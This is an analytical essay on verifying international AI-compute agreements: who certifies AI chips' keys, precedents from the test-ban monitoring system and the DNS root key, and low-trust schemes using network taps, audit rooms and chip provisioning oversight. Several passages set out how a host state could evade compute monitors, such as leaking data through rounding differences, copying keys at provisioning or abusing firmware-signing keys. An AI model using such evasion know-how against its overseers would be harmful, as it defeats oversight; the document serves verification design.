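The designers settled on a rule about people instead of a mathematical one. Baltimore Technologies, a British company, supplied a certificate authority that would issue a station's certificate only if at least *m* out of *n* officials approved the request. The authority's own key was not split, so anyone who gained control of its server might have been able to sign without the officials. A certificate came about in five steps:

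1. A team at the station generated the key pair, as close to the sensor as the equipment allowed.
2. If the team was satisfied with the process, the observers at the site sent the public key to a key management centre in messages that they signed with their own keys.
3. Officials at the centre checked these signatures, along with other evidence that the observers had been at the station.
4. If at least *m* officials approved, the authority issued the certificate and placed it in a directory.
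5. Data centres used the certificate to check the station's data. Some member states ran data centres of their own and could make the same check independently.

Some sensors, such as those deep underground or under the sea, could not produce a standard certificate request, in which a device signs its own public key to prove that it holds the matching private key. For these sensors, the observers read the public key from the device and vouched for it. A "validated" co-signature on a chip's certificate would rest on the same kind of evidence.

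Some contractors also deposited their source code in a form of escrow, which let the organisation review the code without making it public. A chipmaker could deposit its firmware on the same terms, but reviewers would have to confirm that the chips were running the code they had read.

When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, around 2003, between a quarter and a third of the stations were sending signed data. The signatures worked, but the procedures were very time-consuming. At least six contractors in different parts of the world had to agree on technical details. The designers wanted to require more than one person to issue each command to a station, but had not yet built that feature.

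Many of the users found public-key cryptography hard to grasp, even though Crawford and Chadwick describe them as highly motivated. In interviews, people who understood the system were satisfied that it worked but disliked its procedures, its demands on computers and its awkward software, while those who did not understand it thought the burden was too great for the benefit. A treaty body for AI chips would face the same problem with more at stake, since officials who find a check pointless are likely to approve requests without looking at them.

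Crawford and Chadwick judge the project a "qualified success". They conclude that the trust came from things that existed before the project, such as the large number of stations and countries involved and the variety of measuring techniques, and that the signatures could not have created trust without them.

The monitoring organisation is a limited precedent for chips. A nuclear explosion can register on seismometers in many countries, so a forged record from one station would not match the others. A secret training run may leave no record except on the chips that perform it. If the international body certified 5,000 false keys, records from the host's other chips would not reveal them. An international issuer for AI chips would therefore need to make far fewer mistakes than the monitoring organisation can tolerate.

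### The test-ban system in 2026

The CTBTO certifies its stations' keys, although its treaty has never entered into force. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes a system in which a security token at the station generates the key pair, and the public key goes to the certificate authority through a secure web portal. The data centre in Vienna and national data centres check the signatures, and the Vienna centre does not use data with a failed signature to detect events. Each station's equipment sits in a locked enclosure with a switch that reports any intrusion, and the station must authenticate every remote command before executing it.

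Member states nominate the people who manage the keys at the stations. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* announces a three-day course in April 2026 on how to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them. An operator nominated by the host may have a reason to copy the private key, so the system depends on the token to prevent copying. An AI chip would have to protect its own key in the same way, and a host has far more to gain from extracting a chip's key than a station's.

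The organisation is also replacing its certificate system. In a call for bids dated 30 April, *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026), CTBTO sought a new authority, integration of the hardware that guards its keys, and the transfer of certificates issued by a product called UniCERT. Help Net Security's *Baltimore Technologies Introduces UniCERT 5.0* (2002) identifies UniCERT as Baltimore's product, which strengthens the match with Crawford and Chadwick's organisation. The winner had to finish the replacement by 31 October 2026, then support the system and respond to incidents at any hour until the end of 2031. CTBTO's *Deadline Extension No. 2 and Clarifications No. 2 to RFP 2025-0057/MOGAPI* (2026) moved the closing date for bids to 15 June, which would have left the winner at most four and a half months for the replacement.

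A body that certified AI chips would probably also depend on contractors, and a contractor with access to the certificate authority could be as dangerous as a dishonest official. The CTBTO accepts goods and services only from states that have signed the test-ban treaty, but this rule doesn't exclude suppliers from the main rivals, since the United States, China and Russia have all signed. Bidders also had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the technical requirements. This secrecy hinders attackers, but it also prevents independent experts from judging the design.

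### The root key of the internet's naming system

Another important root key helps secure the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. A set of signatures called DNSSEC lets a computer check that nobody has altered the answer, and every chain of these signatures begins with that one key. An affiliate of ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, operates the key and publishes detailed procedures for it under the name IANA.

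IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets two quorums. Three of seven "crypto officers" must take part to switch on the hardware security module, the tamper-resistant device that holds the key, and three must stay while it is on. If the modules fail, five of seven people who hold shares of a second key can combine them to unlock the encrypted backups, but they could not rebuild the root key on their own because the backups stay in the facilities' safes. These people must belong to separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, the top-level list of the naming system.

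The quorum of officers restrains people who follow the rules more than people who break in. Each facility must store everything needed to activate the key, including the officers' smartcards, which are kept in deposit boxes. The officers take home only the metal keys to the boxes. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which appears in the policy. A government that seized the building could force the boxes open and use the cards without any officer's consent, though it would have trouble keeping the seizure secret.

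APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) is one keyholder's account of ICANN's signing ceremonies. ICANN's staff follow a written script and record every action, while the keyholders check seals and serial numbers and watch each step. The keyholders never touch the root key. Anyone can watch the ceremony on a live video stream. When something goes wrong, the participants discuss it afterwards. A faulty lock on a safe once delayed a ceremony by two days, and on another occasion the participants added a plastic shield to hide the contacts of a memory card.

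IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists 63 ceremonies up to November 2026, usually four a year, and gives agendas for later ones up to April 2027. At a typical ceremony, the root key signs the keys that Verisign will use to sign the root zone for the next three months. The ceremonies protect the root key, while Verisign does the everyday signing elsewhere. A treaty body could not let the factory authorities certify chips between ceremonies, so it might hold a ceremony every week and sign a single hash covering all the chips its inspectors had seen.

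Both facilities are in the United States, one in Culpeper, Virginia, and the other in El Segundo, California, where *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) places the August 2026 ceremony. The keyholder who wrote for APNIC worries that the US government could restrict access and prevent foreign keyholders from attending, and asks whether ICANN should add sites elsewhere, perhaps near its offices in Geneva or Singapore. China would have a much stronger objection to a root for AI chips kept only in the United States.

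When the pandemic kept the DNS root's keyholders from travelling, they attended the April 2020 ceremony remotely, and the operators signed enough keys at that one ceremony to last nine months instead of three. A treaty body could not build up a similar reserve, because it cannot certify chips that do not exist yet, so new chips would have to wait if a crisis closed its site.

In October 2026 ICANN changed the root key for only the second time. It had postponed the first change from 2017 to 2018 because signals from some of the computers that look up names suggested they were not ready. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it when the modules protecting it reached the end of their support. ICANN then bought modules from another vendor and generated a replacement key in April 2024. The public half appeared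 in the root zone in January 2025, which gave computers 21 months to learn it.

The new key took over on 11 October 2026, and the old one is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Four days after the change, ICANN announced that it had gone as planned but that it was assessing problems reported on some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, Japan's domain registry. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, in the German newsletter Domain Brief, reports no known major outages. It cites an administrator who said that mail servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed domains, which left emails undelivered.

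ICANN took almost two and a half years to switch to its new root key after generating it, largely because it doesn't control the computers that rely on the key. A treaty body would only need to update the parties' own checkers, so it could introduce a new root much faster. Recertifying all the existing chips would take longer. If someone had stolen the old key, the body could not trust every certificate signed with it, so inspectors might have to return to data centres to examine chips they had already certified.

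### Whether a custodian can be neutral

The best-known reason to distrust a neutral custodian is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. Switzerland's neutrality was part of its appeal. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company. They had it sell many customers machines with weakened encryption, then read those customers' messages. Most of the company's employees did not know about the operation. The BND left in the early 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the operation in February 2020.

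The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines because they correctly suspected that the company had ties to the West. A Chinese negotiator could fairly cite this as a reason not to store a root key in a neutral capital. Unlike an international body, Crypto AG was a private company whose customers had no say in how it was run. But governments have used international organisations as cover too. In January 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence for itself.

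Even honest staff would have to rely on equipment that others made. IANA's policy requires hardware security modules certified under FIPS 140, a US federal standard. Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator with the NSA's backdoor, was also part of a US standard. A similar flaw in a module could expose the root key.

The usual reply is that an open procedure can replace trust in the custodian. Viewers of a DNS ceremony don't have to trust ICANN's staff, because they can see what the staff do. Crypto AG's owners, by contrast, depended on secrecy about both the company and its machines. A treaty body could let each rival appoint some of the officers, inspect the building and put its own seals on the safes. If it also kept a transparency log, witnesses could match each entry with a ceremony they had attended.

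The reply is convincing about what people do in the room, but witnesses cannot see inside the module. They would not know if it generated a weak key or if its maker could extract a copy. Two modules from rival countries could each generate part of the key, so that a backdoor in one would not expose the whole key, but the parties would then be back to splitting the key. Openness also would not prevent the country where the key is stored from seizing it, but the other parties would find out quickly and could refuse any certificate logged after the seizure.

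A ceremony also cannot show that the keys on the list belong to real chips. A treaty body would need to publish its factory inspectors' records along with its ceremony records. Otherwise, it might sign a chipmaker's false keys without the witnesses noticing.

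## Verifying without a shared root

Some researchers would rather avoid the question of who certifies AI chips, because they doubt that any state will accept a rival's chips, whoever certifies them. Cankaya gives the fullest statement of this view in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper describes a way to check AI data centres without either side having to trust chips made by the other. It is a draft that invites criticism, and nobody has built the system.

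### Trusting only domestic chips

One of the paper's requirements is "no single chain of trust". Attestation depends on a chip's supply chain, and Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own governments. Each party therefore treats a processor as untrusted, even after inspecting it, unless the party's own country made and assembled it. It also treats software as untrusted unless its own country wrote the code or somebody can prove mathematically that the code is correct. This applies Simmons's principle, that each party should need to trust only what it contributed, to AI data centres.

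The rule is strict because nobody knows how to show that a complex chip is free of hidden flaws. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The paper quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that no single technique gives enough protection, but recommends combining several.

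Both sides would still have to trust a few optical parts that contain no processors. The most important is a splitter, which copies the light in one fibre into two. The simplest kind is made of glass strands fused together, and an inspector can check it with a microscope. Another part, a data diode, lets signals pass in only one direction.

### Following one request

Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model in the host's data centre. The host has divided its chips into sealed units, perhaps a few hundred chips each, which can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. The monitor has supplied a network tap, a device that copies passing data, for each cable. The check then works as follows:

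1. The question enters the unit and the answer leaves it. The tap hashes this traffic in batches without interpreting it, signs the hashes and sends only those to the monitor.
2. A splitter gives the host a copy of whatever the tap sends. The host computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, which would expose any extra data. It also retransmits the signal on its own schedule, so that the tap cannot hide messages in the timing. Another splitter lets the monitor's equipment confirm that the host changed nothing else.
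3. The host keeps the original data and a list of what each batch contains. The monitor keeps the hashes. It cannot read the data from them, but the host can no longer alter the data without causing a mismatch.
4. Later, the monitor picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to a sealed audit room inside the host's data centre.
5. The host supplies the matching data, with details of the model, hardware and software that produced the answer. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the monitor and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, runs the model again and compares the answers.
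6. Each cluster also checks whether the treaty allowed the work. If all the clusters agree, the room releases a short result to both sides. If they disagree, it releases nothing and the parties investigate.

The host fails the check outright if it cannot supply data that matches a hash. If the data matches but the model gives a different answer, the host may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the parties have to find out which.

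Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, and the monitor may have none made in its own country. Cankaya would have a simple trusted device control a fast untrusted chip. The device would send the chip the question but not the host's answer, then compare the two answers, so a corrupted chip would have no answer to copy. However, Baker and colleagues warn that a backdoor could compromise tests run on the host's type of chip. The host supplies the inputs, so it could include a pattern that triggers the backdoor and makes every chip of that type give the same false answer. They suggest repeating some of the work on the monitor's own hardware.

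### A separate root for each side

The monitor has to know that the signed hashes came from its own tap and not from an imitation that the host built, so the tap needs a key certified by an authority in the monitor's country. The host likewise needs a root for its own cluster in the audit room. But neither side's checker needs the other's root certificate. Even if the host's chipmaker certified 5,000 keys on a server, the monitor's evidence would not change, because the monitor relies on nothing that the chipmaker signed.

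The host would still have a rival's chips in its data centre, with the monitor's tap handling its traffic and the monitor's cluster processing its secrets. Cankaya answers that the host does not need to know what is inside these devices, because it can watch and filter everything that leaves them.

Other treaty members would be in a weaker position. If the monitor showed them a hash signed by its own tap, they would have to trust its claim that the tap had produced it. The treaty could solve this by requiring both the host and the monitor to sign each day's hashes, since both receive them. A record with both signatures could be false only if the two rivals had colluded or someone had stolen both keys. A country with no chip industry that wanted to monitor others itself would have to borrow an ally's devices and accept the ally's root.

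### A data centre that both sides trust

Other proposals would repeat the work in a single data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version in which the host hands over a full record of a training run, and the centre repeats short segments to check whether they lead to the declared result. They call such a facility "a tall order" and estimate that it would take one to six years to develop. The host must be confident that its models won't leak, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that rivals could gain enough confidence in existing chips, so new ones might be necessary. In the short term, the parties could limit how much data leaves the building and employ resident staff with little outside contact, but this would take more political will.

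Baker and colleagues propose that the monitor supply, guard and operate the computers, so that it can trust the results, while the host controls what leaves the building. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also allows the reverse, in which the host repeats the work inside an enclosure that the monitor controls.

Cankaya's audit room needs no computer that both sides trust, but either side could sabotage an audit. A guilty host could program its cluster to approve everything, and the resulting disagreement between clusters would stop the room from releasing a damning result, though the monitor would know that the clusters had disagreed. The monitor could also cause a disagreement to cast suspicion on an innocent host. In either case, the third party's cluster would be the best evidence of who was lying, so the rivals would still have to agree on a third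 party.

### Guarding the data centre

A network tap is useless if the host can send data out another way. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cables, everyone who enters, and the devices they touch. Sensors would detect radio and sound signals, and inspectors would examine random samples of the optical parts. Power lines would need filters, because a computer can send data over the lines by varying its power use. Blocking every bit is unrealistic, so the aim is to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits per second.

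The audit room would need stricter protection. The monitor's cluster there handles the host's models and customer data, so even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room might hold only three server racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy, using parts that factories already make. Hardware tests have yet to support these targets. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They point out that other researchers have built similar filtering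 devices that run at full speed.

### Repeating the computation exactly

Running the same model twice can give slightly different answers, because AI chips round numbers and the result depends on the order of the calculations. If an audit tolerates small differences, a host can hide data in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that about 0.1 bits could be hidden in each token, the fragment of text that a model produces at each step. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens per second, the host could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

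This leak could defeat the whole system if the treaty limits training, because a tap on the outside connection cannot stop a secret training run inside the data centre. The tap can only make it hard to get the resulting model out, or to use it for customers unnoticed.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also by Cankaya, describes a way to close the leak. The method uses software on ordinary processors to copy every rounding decision a GPU makes, so the monitor can reproduce an answer exactly without owning the same GPU. Cankaya demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small language model.

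Emulating an AI chip is slow, and an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that it costs around 10,000 times as much as using the real one. Random sampling could still make it affordable. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day, so 3,000 daily checks would cover one request in 5.7 million. If each check cost 10,000 times as much as the original request, the checks would add about 0.2% to the fleet's computing bill.

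Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference, the running of a finished model. Readers raised this in comments on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the version of the working paper that Cankaya posted for discussion. One objected that a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent an exact match, and that each training step depends on the ones before it. Cankaya replied that inference is usually repeatable already, and suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready. To monitor training directly, the parties would need either a sealed perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster connections between chips.

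Another reader worried that a host might cheat just rarely enough for its violations to look like false alarms caused by ordinary malfunctions, which the monitor would gradually learn to ignore. Cankaya acknowledges that the parties would need an agreed procedure for distinguishing faults from cheating, but does not specify one. The problem is worst for rules about what an AI model is used for, because applying them takes more judgement than applying a limit on the size of training runs.

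### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the audit room. It proves mathematically that a computation produced a given result without revealing the private data that went in, so the monitor's machines would never have to handle the host's secrets.

The computation needed for these proofs is already less of an obstacle than it might seem. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all passed, the monitor could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of requests had broken the rules. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger.

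The bigger difficulty is that these proofs work with whole numbers and do not reproduce a GPU's rounding, so their answers can differ slightly from the host's. Running a GPU emulator inside a proof might solve this, but nobody has shown how to do it efficiently. Standard proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, which a company might want to keep secret. Cankaya therefore treats the proofs as a later replacement for the audit room.

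### Six layers of evidence

A treaty need not depend on any one technical system. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, and think each could eventually verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips' own signed reports | The monitor may not trust the suppliers |
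| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | The most thorough taps require redesigned equipment beside the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical measurements, combined with partial re-computation | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report violations | A host may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Staff who reveal violations by accident | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
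| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Of the available verification methods, only the security features in AI chips depend on the chips' root certificate. China could therefore reject NVIDIA's root and still have other evidence about American data centres. The methods also protect one another. For example, a host that tampered with its chips would need engineers to do the work, and any of them might reveal it.

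The verification layers that rely on people could be ready soonest, but they may weaken as AI takes over more of the work. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its first Gemini models. A secret project that used AI to do engineering work could involve far fewer people.

Power readings have limits too. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a host that controls its chips' clock speeds, number formats and idle states. The monitor measures only total power, so it cannot determine how many operations the chips performed per unit of energy. It also cannot confirm from power readings that the declared work took place.

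Taps and power meters in declared data centres cannot detect hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI used public sources to catalogue large facilities and located those housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Cankaya treats hidden data centres as a separate problem and agrees with a commenter that the parties would need a trusted way to track chips.

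Tracking chips would not necessarily require a shared root. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel identify GPUs by small physical differences instead of stored keys. They recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A monitor could record each chip's fingerprint at the factory and check it on later visits, but it would need access to the factory.

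### Two security processors, one from each bloc

A compromise would keep the security hardware beside the AI chip but divide control of it between the blocs. *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs, the proposed tamper-proof units for AI chips, suggests giving each unit two security processors, with each bloc designing and manufacturing one to the same specification (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). All data would pass through both, and the unit could lock if their outputs differed. The monitor could check the unit's reports using its own bloc's root, and a backdoor in the rival's processor would not be enough to falsify them.

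Some mechanism still has to compare the outputs, and a host that could open the unit might rewire it to ignore one processor, so both blocs would have to trust the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not let one bloc supply all the security processors for its rival's chips, because that bloc could deliberately add a flaw and use it to restrict how its rival used the chips.

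The paired design seems to carry a similar risk. If the unit locks whenever the outputs differ, a rival's processor could disable a chip by returning a wrong output. Disagreement in Cankaya's audit room would delay a result but leave the AI chips running.

Aarne and Petrie do not think that an increase in security costs from, for example, 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price would rule out the idea. They leave the technical details of combining the processors to later work. The design suits a world with two main blocs. Other countries could rely on it too if they believed the two blocs would not collude.

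### The case for on-chip attestation

Supporters of on-chip attestation argue that it could cover more hardware with less intrusion. Baker and colleagues note that precise outside monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, so millions of devices would have to be made and installed. On-chip features would already be built into the chips. They can also show directly which code and data a chip used, while inspectors relying on outside devices have to infer this. That precision will matter more if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, because a violation could then be hidden in a smaller amount of unexplained computation.

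On-chip reports could also reduce the need for inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a chip could attest to its general location without anyone visiting it. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, argue that verification built into hardware could let countries export AI chips widely while protecting privacy and avoiding intrusive surveillance.

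The argument about scale is stronger than the one about intrusion. A host state could attack chips in its own buildings. Baker and colleagues suggest security cameras as one defence, so the monitor might need physical access anyway. On-chip methods also can't yet do everything a treaty would require. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that detailed checks of workloads are "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", although confidential computing is getting closer to allowing them.

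New hardware would also take years to spread. *Part II* of the flexHEG series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, from when a manufacturer starts work. Baker and colleagues think states might begin with methods that are closer to ready and improve on-chip security over a longer period.

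States that trusted neither approach would have harsher options. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), they could give each other full visibility into the work on their AI chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but would then lose the economic benefits of running their existing AI models.

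## What each arrangement demands of chipmakers

Any arrangement that relies on the chips' own signatures needs somebody to vouch that each certified key is inside a genuine chip and that no other copy of the key exists. One view is that only the maker can do this, because only the maker is present at provisioning, when the chip gets its key. Co-signing, a shared root key and an international body all depend on outsiders being able to do it too. Whether they can depends on what happens during provisioning.

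### From a blank chip to a signed certificate

Two open-source projects have published detailed provisioning procedures. One is Caliptra, the security block that lets an owner add certificates. The other is OpenTitan, a design for a similar block. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* and OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, a chip goes through roughly these steps:

1. A foundry prints the circuits on a silicon wafer. Each chip starts with its fuses unset and most of its functions locked.
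2. A testing machine unlocks the chip with a password-like token, checks that it works and writes an identification number into its fuses. The machine can lock the chip again before it travels to the plant that packages it.
3. At the packaging plant, another machine unlocks the chip and writes in hashes of the keys that will authorise its firmware.
4. The chip receives or generates its secret and stores it.
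5. The chip derives a key pair from the secret and outputs a certificate request. The request contains the public key and an authentication code, which only someone with a particular secret key can compute.
6. The testing machine passes the request to a hardware security module, which checks the code and signs the certificate.
7. The machine switches the chip to its production state, which closes most debugging access. Fuses record the change, so nobody can reverse it.

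A copy of the secret could escape in step 4. Steps 5 and 6 are where someone could slip in a false device.

### Where a copy could survive

A chip's secret can be created inside the chip, or created by an outside machine and injected. For injection, OpenTitan uses a local server with a hardware security module attached. The chip sends the server a temporary public key, the server encrypts the secret with it, and the chip decrypts the result. This hides the secret from the testing machine and the plant's staff, but whoever controls the server could keep a copy. CHIPS Alliance's specification, *Caliptra*, warns of another danger, that somebody could inject the same secret into several chips.

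NVIDIA seems to have used some form of injection for the H100, since Nertney describes the company destroying its copies of the private keys.

With on-chip generation, a circuit inside the chip generates the secret as a random number, so no factory machine has to handle it. This removes the easiest opportunity to copy the secret, but the chipmaker still designs the circuit and could make its numbers predictable, as the NSA did with Dual_EC_DRBG. The company could also leak the secret through the software that runs on the chip during provisioning, which an OpenTitan chip accepts because the maker has signed it. In Caliptra, a block that chipmakers build into larger chips, the boot code sends the new random value to an address the chipmaker chose when it built the block in, and a dishonest company might choose one that a testing machine can read.

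Caliptra also allows the chip to combine its own random number with one from outside. Under a treaty, the monitor could supply the outside number, ideally encrypted so that the factory could not record it. Like the second value that an owner can add after delivery, this number would protect against a rigged generator, but the protection would still depend on the chip's circuits.

### A false device on the line

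CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that with Caliptra's first version, an attacker between the chip and the security module could submit a false certificate request and receive a valid certificate for a key that is not in any chip. The authentication code in step 5 is meant to prevent this. OpenTitan uses a similar code, and its designers assume that the foundry and the packaging company will not conspire to defeat it.

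These defences protect an honest chipmaker from thieves and contractors, but a dishonest chipmaker could still deceive a monitor, because it controls the equipment that checks the codes and could approve a key held on a laptop.

Having someone else sign the identity certificate is easy by comparison. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem* (Trippel, Munjal et al.) describes three ways to issue it. A company that makes chips for its own use can sign for itself. A company that sells on the open market signs before delivery. A company that builds chips for one particular buyer can collect the certificate requests and send them to the buyer, who signs when the chips arrive. A government could take the buyer's place, but it would know only that the chipmaker had sent the requests.

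Outsiders can therefore vouch for part of what a monitor needs. They can confirm that a key is in a particular chip by connecting to the chip and challenging it, but no test of a finished chip can show that the key has no copy. To know that, they must have watched the key being created and understood the equipment that created it. The maker is better placed but cannot be certain either, because the foundry or the packaging company could leak the key, and OpenTitan's designers trust neither to keep secrets. Even a key that had no copies when its chip left the factory may be copied later, since researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial hardware.

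### The same line with foreign observers

The table assumes that the two rivals and a neutral state each post an observer at every stage. It shows what the observers could do and what they might still miss.

| Stage | What the observers do | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Making the wafers | Count the wafers and confirm that the machines print the agreed design | A flaw that reviewers overlooked in the design |
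| Moving the chips | Check seals and identification numbers | A swap before the seals went on |
| Creating the secret | Supply part of the random number or guard the machine that injects the secret | A circuit that leaks the result |
| Requesting the certificate | Read the public key from the chip with their own equipment | A test socket that passes the challenge to a hidden server |
| Signing | Sign only the keys they have read | A colleague who signs without looking |
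| Discarding faulty chips | Watch the chips' destruction and cross their numbers off the list | Working chips that left earlier as scrap |

Under co-signing, each state could install its own security module beside the chipmaker's. With a shared root key, the observers could send each day's list of keys to their capitals for the quorum to sign. An international body could do both jobs with a single team. None of these arrangements has to slow the production line, because the signers can sign the keys after the chips have moved on.

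Petrie and Aarne suggest a method for flexHEG units that would demand even less of chipmakers. Each party observing manufacturing would publish its own table of the units' public keys, and third parties would check that the tables agreed. A chipmaker would have to admit the observers but would not have to change its certificates or its chips. The observers would, however, learn how many chips the company was making and how many failed, which it would normally hide from competitors.

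Aarne and Petrie propose much heavier oversight for the security processor in a flexHEG unit. They would lock the manufacturing equipment to the agreed design, so switching designs would require an international representative's approval. Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc would keep someone on site. Investigators would check the staff for links to intelligence agencies. A party other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and chips from each production line would go to testing sites at random. Customers would receive random assortments of finished devices, so a saboteur could not steer a bad batch to a chosen buyer.

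They would also publish the procedures and pay specialist teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat them. They argue that secrecy would achieve little because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway.

The argument for this system is that its layers of protection are independent. To get altered chips through, an attacker would need to compromise manufacturing equipment, the random assignment of chips and a testing site, and then hope that no inspector examined one of the chips closely. This argument is convincing for altered chips but much less so for copied keys. One compromised provisioning server could copy thousands of keys, and every chip would still match its design and pass every later test. A treaty with few inspectors should therefore post them at the provisioning station first.

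### How many chips to test

Aarne and Petrie would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. Inspectors would feed the devices unexpected inputs, check that tampering disables them and compare detailed images of the chips with the design.

Suppose a factory's output includes *n* bad chips and inspectors test each chip with probability *p*. Each bad chip avoids testing with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that inspectors test at least one is therefore:

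1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If there are 1,000 bad chips, testing one chip in 1,000 gives about a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. The table gives the results for other numbers.

| Bad chips | Testing 1 in 10,000 | Testing 1 in 1,000 | Testing 3 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

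Testing one chip in 1,000 would probably expose a secret training run on thousands of altered chips. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model might require only one compromised device, which inspectors would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of testing.

The formula also assumes that the tests detect every bad chip. If they detected only half, the 63% chance would fall to 39%. Some backdoors might show up only in images, and Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled chips. If inspectors imaged one sampled chip in ten, they would check only one chip in 10,000 for those backdoors, and 1,000 bad chips would probably get through.

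Faster imaging could reduce the coverage further. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping many copies down to different layers and scanning them all at once. This would produce a full picture of the design, but inspectors would see only one layer of each chip and could miss changes to that chip's other layers.

Testing three chips in 100 would catch much smaller batches, but a factory that made 100,000 chips would have to give up 3,000 instead of 100. If the tests destroyed every chip tested, the factory would lose $90 million instead of $3 million, at the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use.

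Even testing every chip would not find keys that a dishonest chipmaker had certified on a server, because those keys are not in chips. Inspectors would also need to sample the certificates.

### The firmware-signing key

Even if the observers succeeded completely, the chipmaker could still defeat the treaty with its firmware-signing key. Each certified key would exist only in one genuine chip, and both rivals would have signed every certificate, but the chipmaker could approve an update that makes a chip count only half of its computation. The chip would then sign the false total with its genuine key.

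If the monitor kept its own list of approved firmware hashes, it would notice an unfamiliar version, but it might still approve a version with a hidden flaw. It could also miss a change to the first code that runs when the chip starts, because no earlier code measures it. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may need to strip a chip and scan the memory that holds this code. Ideally, they would need to scan only the small program that starts everything else.

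Baker and colleagues list the designer's "usual authority to sign firmware updates" among the problems with an untrusted designer, and conclude that a secure way to revoke its key appears necessary. Once the key is revoked, someone else must sign security fixes, even though the designer is best able to write them.

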